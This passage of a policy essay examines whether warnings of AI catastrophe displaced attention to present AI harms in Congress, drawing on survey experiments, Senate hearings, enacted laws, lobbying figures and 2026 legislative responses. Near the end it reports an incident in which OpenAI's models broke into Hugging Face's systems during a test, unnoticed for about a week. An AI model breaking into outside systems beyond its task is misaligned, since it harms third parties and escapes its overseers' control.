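| June 2024 | 4,800 in the U.S. | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Ratings of immediate harms did not fall consistently. The only result that supports the critics is the drop of 0.42 in May, which just missed the usual standard of significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. The June study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one picked at random, found no such drop. The only effect on immediate harms that clearly remained significant after the correction was the rise in the February study, which counts against the critics' view.

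*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treated this result as proof that the claim about distraction was false. The experiments show that reading one alarming story doesn't make people indifferent to another. But participants could rate both dangers highly, while a committee chair has a fixed number of hearing days and can be equally worried about two problems yet schedule a hearing on only one. Reading five headlines is also a weak substitute for months of briefings by an aide whom a senator trusts. A 2026 review of research on how people come to see AI as humanlike, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

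### Six hearings on overseeing AI

Congressional hearings are closer to what the critics had in mind. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, had a Horizon fellow in his office who had come directly from OpenAI, and he was proposing to license advanced AI, so his subcommittee was a likely place for catastrophe scenarios to displace other AI harms.

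The subjects of the hearings don't fit that prediction well. One was about AI's effect on journalism and another about election deepfakes. The panel at the second hearing was the most likely to dwell on catastrophe. Its witnesses were Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The last hearing had witnesses from both camps, including Helen Toner from CSET, which Open Philanthropy had funded, and Margaret Mitchell, who had studied AI ethics at Google.

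Leach thinks present harms got too little attention, but she mainly blames the industry's promises. Company witnesses told senators that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it and that regulation should protect American values and America's lead. Senators repeated these claims and often dropped the qualifications. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer or address climate change. At the second, Blumenthal mentioned both among AI's "enormously productive uses."

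In Leach's view, talk of catastrophe did not make senators willing to restrain companies either. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he said a pause in development was not going to happen. Leach concludes that Blumenthal would not consider limiting the companies' power. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the licensing framework Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed by September 2023.

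Her study cannot show how much time senators gave to each kind of harm, because she looked for recurring ideas about technology and progress and did not count minutes or questions. She also overstates the industry's share of the witnesses. She writes that industry representatives made up ten of 16 participants, but her own list has 21 people and places only eight of them solely in the technology industry. Including people with other past or present ties to the industry brings the total to 13. Still, if promises of cures and warnings about China took up time that senators might have spent on bias, Open Philanthropy's grants were at most one cause among several.

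### What Congress passed

The legislative record is the strongest evidence against the original charge. In her February 2026 talk, Wagstaff, the former fellow in Senator Mark Kelly's office, listed the main federal laws with AI provisions enacted since 2023.

| Congress | Law | Provisions on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Defense authorization acts for 2024 and 2025 | Trials in aerial refueling and shipyards, rewards for finding flaws in AI systems, a prize for watermarking, research and education |
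| 2023–24 | FAA Reauthorization Act | AI for airport efficiency and safety, and for training air traffic controllers |
| 2023–24 | Fire Grants and Safety Act | A study of AI methods for overseeing nuclear reactors |
| 2023–24 | DETECT Fentanyl and Xylazine Act | Permission to use AI to detect new drugs |
| 2025–26 | Take It Down Act | A ban on intimate images shared without consent, real or computer-generated, which platforms must remove within 48 hours of a request |
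| 2025–26 | One Big Beautiful Bill Act | Money for AI in drones, defense audits and research |
| 2025–26 | GENIUS Act | AI to detect money laundering |
| 2025–26 | Defense authorization act for 2026 | Research institutes, teams to assess and test models, a committee on AI futures, a ban on using DeepSeek's AI |

Most of these provisions promote the use of AI or pay for research. Wagstaff counted no regulation of AI in the first of the two Congresses. The clearest exception in the second, the Take It Down Act, addresses a harm that was already happening to identifiable people, the kind the critics feared Congress would ignore. It imposes duties on people who share the images and the platforms that host them, but not on the companies that build image generators.

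The closest thing to a law about catastrophe is the part of the 2026 defense act that set up model assessment and the committee on AI futures. It applies within the Defense Department, and Wagstaff summarizes its purpose as "risk mitigation." Congress passed neither licensing nor the consumer literacy bill that Wagstaff had worked on.

Catastrophic risk did not take up Congress's one chance to legislate on AI. Critics could still argue that the talk of extinction in 2023 took up months in which Congress might have passed a law on privacy or biased algorithms. That is possible, but Congress had been failing to pass a general privacy law long before Open Philanthropy paid for any fellows. California passed one in 2018. It seems unlikely that talk about pandemics stopped a federal law that was about to pass in 2023.

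California has also legislated on both catastrophic risks and other AI concerns. In 2024 it required developers of generative AI to describe their training data, and in 2025 it required companies building the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks. Its legislature passes hundreds of laws a year and can take up more issues than Congress, so this doesn't refute Venkatasubramanian's point about Washington. But it suggests that the two kinds of law compete only when a legislature can pass very few.

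The critics' case is stronger for the executive branch, which can act without Congress. Biden's 2023 executive order set precise thresholds and reporting duties based on catastrophic scenarios, although it also addressed civil rights, workers and privacy.

### The lobbying campaigns of 2024

Groups worried about AI catastrophe began lobbying Congress in late 2023. The Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety registered their first lobbyists, and each spent close to $100,000 in the last three months of the year, according to Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* in Politico. The Center for AI Safety had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022 and had organized the May 2023 letter in which AI executives and researchers warned of a "risk of extinction." Critics told Politico that the lobbying was a smokescreen to head off regulation and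 competition.

The smokescreen theory became harder to believe a few months later, when Politico reported that IBM and Meta were leading a loosely coordinated campaign against the safety groups' ideas, with Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch also involved. Campaigners told lawmakers that AI was a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would give China the advantage. Large technology companies that wanted talk of extinction as cover would have had little reason to pay people to argue against it. A narrower version of the theory could still apply to OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked for licensing.

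Several lawmakers had become less alarmed by then. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out. In 2024, as co-chair of the House AI task force, he told Politico that before legislating he would need to know "the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop." Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the task force, called licensing "the wrong path." Senator Todd Young, one of Schumer's allies on AI, said people grew more comfortable with the government's existing steps as they learned about the models.

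Politico credited the campaign with softening key lawmakers' views. Obernolte had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, but the lawmakers may also have changed their minds because the disasters described in 2023 had not happened, or because of results such as RAND's finding on chatbots and biological attacks. Whoever prompted Lieu's question, it was a reasonable one for a legislator to ask about a scenario.

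AI policy experts were more worried about companies than Politico's first investigation might suggest. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews from January and February 2024, including one with a congressional staffer and one with a former staffer. In 15 of them, people named agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials discuss, as an important way for companies to gain influence. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy. They described companies warning of an arms race with China and presenting safety and innovation as opposites. An AI ethics researcher thought that attention to text and image generators allowed police, military and surveillance uses to go unnoticed. Companies could cause this kind of displacement without mentioning extinction.

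Most of the experts feared that industry pressure would lead to weak rules or none. Only three said companies might use regulation against competitors, which was Raji's objection to licensing. The former staffer also said that giving congressional offices more technical expertise, as company-funded placements do, sometimes made them less likely to choose "the most extreme" forms of regulation.

Wei and colleagues asked only about companies' influence, so their study cannot show whether Open Philanthropy or its grantees had more or less. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, which paid for the research with gifts from its supporters. Most of the people interviewed did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, but the sample was small and not random.

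The lobbying numbers are less ambiguous. Clients hired 2,136 people to lobby on AI in 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them, according to Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*. Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026) reports. At their late-2023 rate, the two safety nonprofits would together have spent about $800,000 a year. The Center for AI Policy complained in *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* that its side had far less money than the technology companies.

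That comparison leaves out Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND and CSET, which don't count as lobbying. They totaled well over $100 million, far more than the safety groups spent on lobbyists, so most of the donor's spending falls outside registered lobbying. The grants paid for research, training and salaries over several years, and much of the money had nothing to do with catastrophe.

By September 2024, lawmakers and lobbyists were crediting the industry's campaign for the lack of AI legislation, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Lobbyists have a reason to claim such a success, and most bills fail in Congress anyway. Still, many companies got the result they wanted, while neither Raji's supporters nor Alstott's got the laws they had asked for.

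The companies were also divided. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claimed to have $125 million for the 2026 elections. Meta and Anthropic financed other groups, with plans to spend $65 million and $20 million respectively. Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill, and he lost his congressional primary. Most of its early ads did not mention AI, so its victories are weak evidence of what voters thought of the issue, but they may still make members of Congress more cautious about sponsoring similar bills.

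### Incidents that lawmakers could cite

In 2026 lawmakers had actual events to discuss. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reported that in September ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, called these incidents "warning shots" in a letter to House leaders of both parties. They asked for immediate action on bills about AI oversight, security and transparency, with a focus on dangers to critical infrastructure and the financial system.

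Lieu and Obernolte both signed the letter. The incidents were the kind of example Lieu had asked for in 2024, a harm that had already occurred and that a law might prevent. Signing was a smaller change for Obernolte, since the letter did not ask for the licensing he had rejected. In early June, before the July break-in at Hugging Face, he and Lori Trahan had published a draft bill that would require safety audits. The incidents may have made him more impatient for a law, but they cannot explain why he started writing one.

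The incidents also blur the distinction between present harms and predicted catastrophes, which the displacement argument depends on. A break-in at a real company is a present harm, and Congress could respond with ordinary rules on security and disclosure. But the ten members treated it as a sign of "true catastrophes" to come, which still requires a scenario about what more capable systems would do. Someone who doubts that scenario can support the same rules because companies should not let their software attack other companies.

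Lawmakers still depend on others to tell them about AI incidents. The members noted that OpenAI did not know for roughly a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, and they did not want to rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting." In 2023 critics asked who chose the scenarios that reached Congress. The companies responsible for incidents have much of the control over which ones reach Congress, because they run the tests and decide what to publish. Hawley's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in could obtain information that OpenAI has not volunteered.

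The letter did not produce a quick vote. President Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax" two days before the letter's release, and Speaker Mike Johnson canceled the next day's votes, so the House left early for a recess that would last through the midterm elections. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. The question combined AI, a subject that can include extinction, with data centers, which mostly raise concerns about electricity, water and land, so the answers don't show which worried people more.

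By December, Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act, a bill she had written with Obernolte, and was considering going ahead without him. The new version would let states keep AI laws stricter than the federal one, which would protect many state rules on present harms. It would also expand safety incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The revised bill would give both members worried about discrimination and members worried about loss of control reasons to vote for it.
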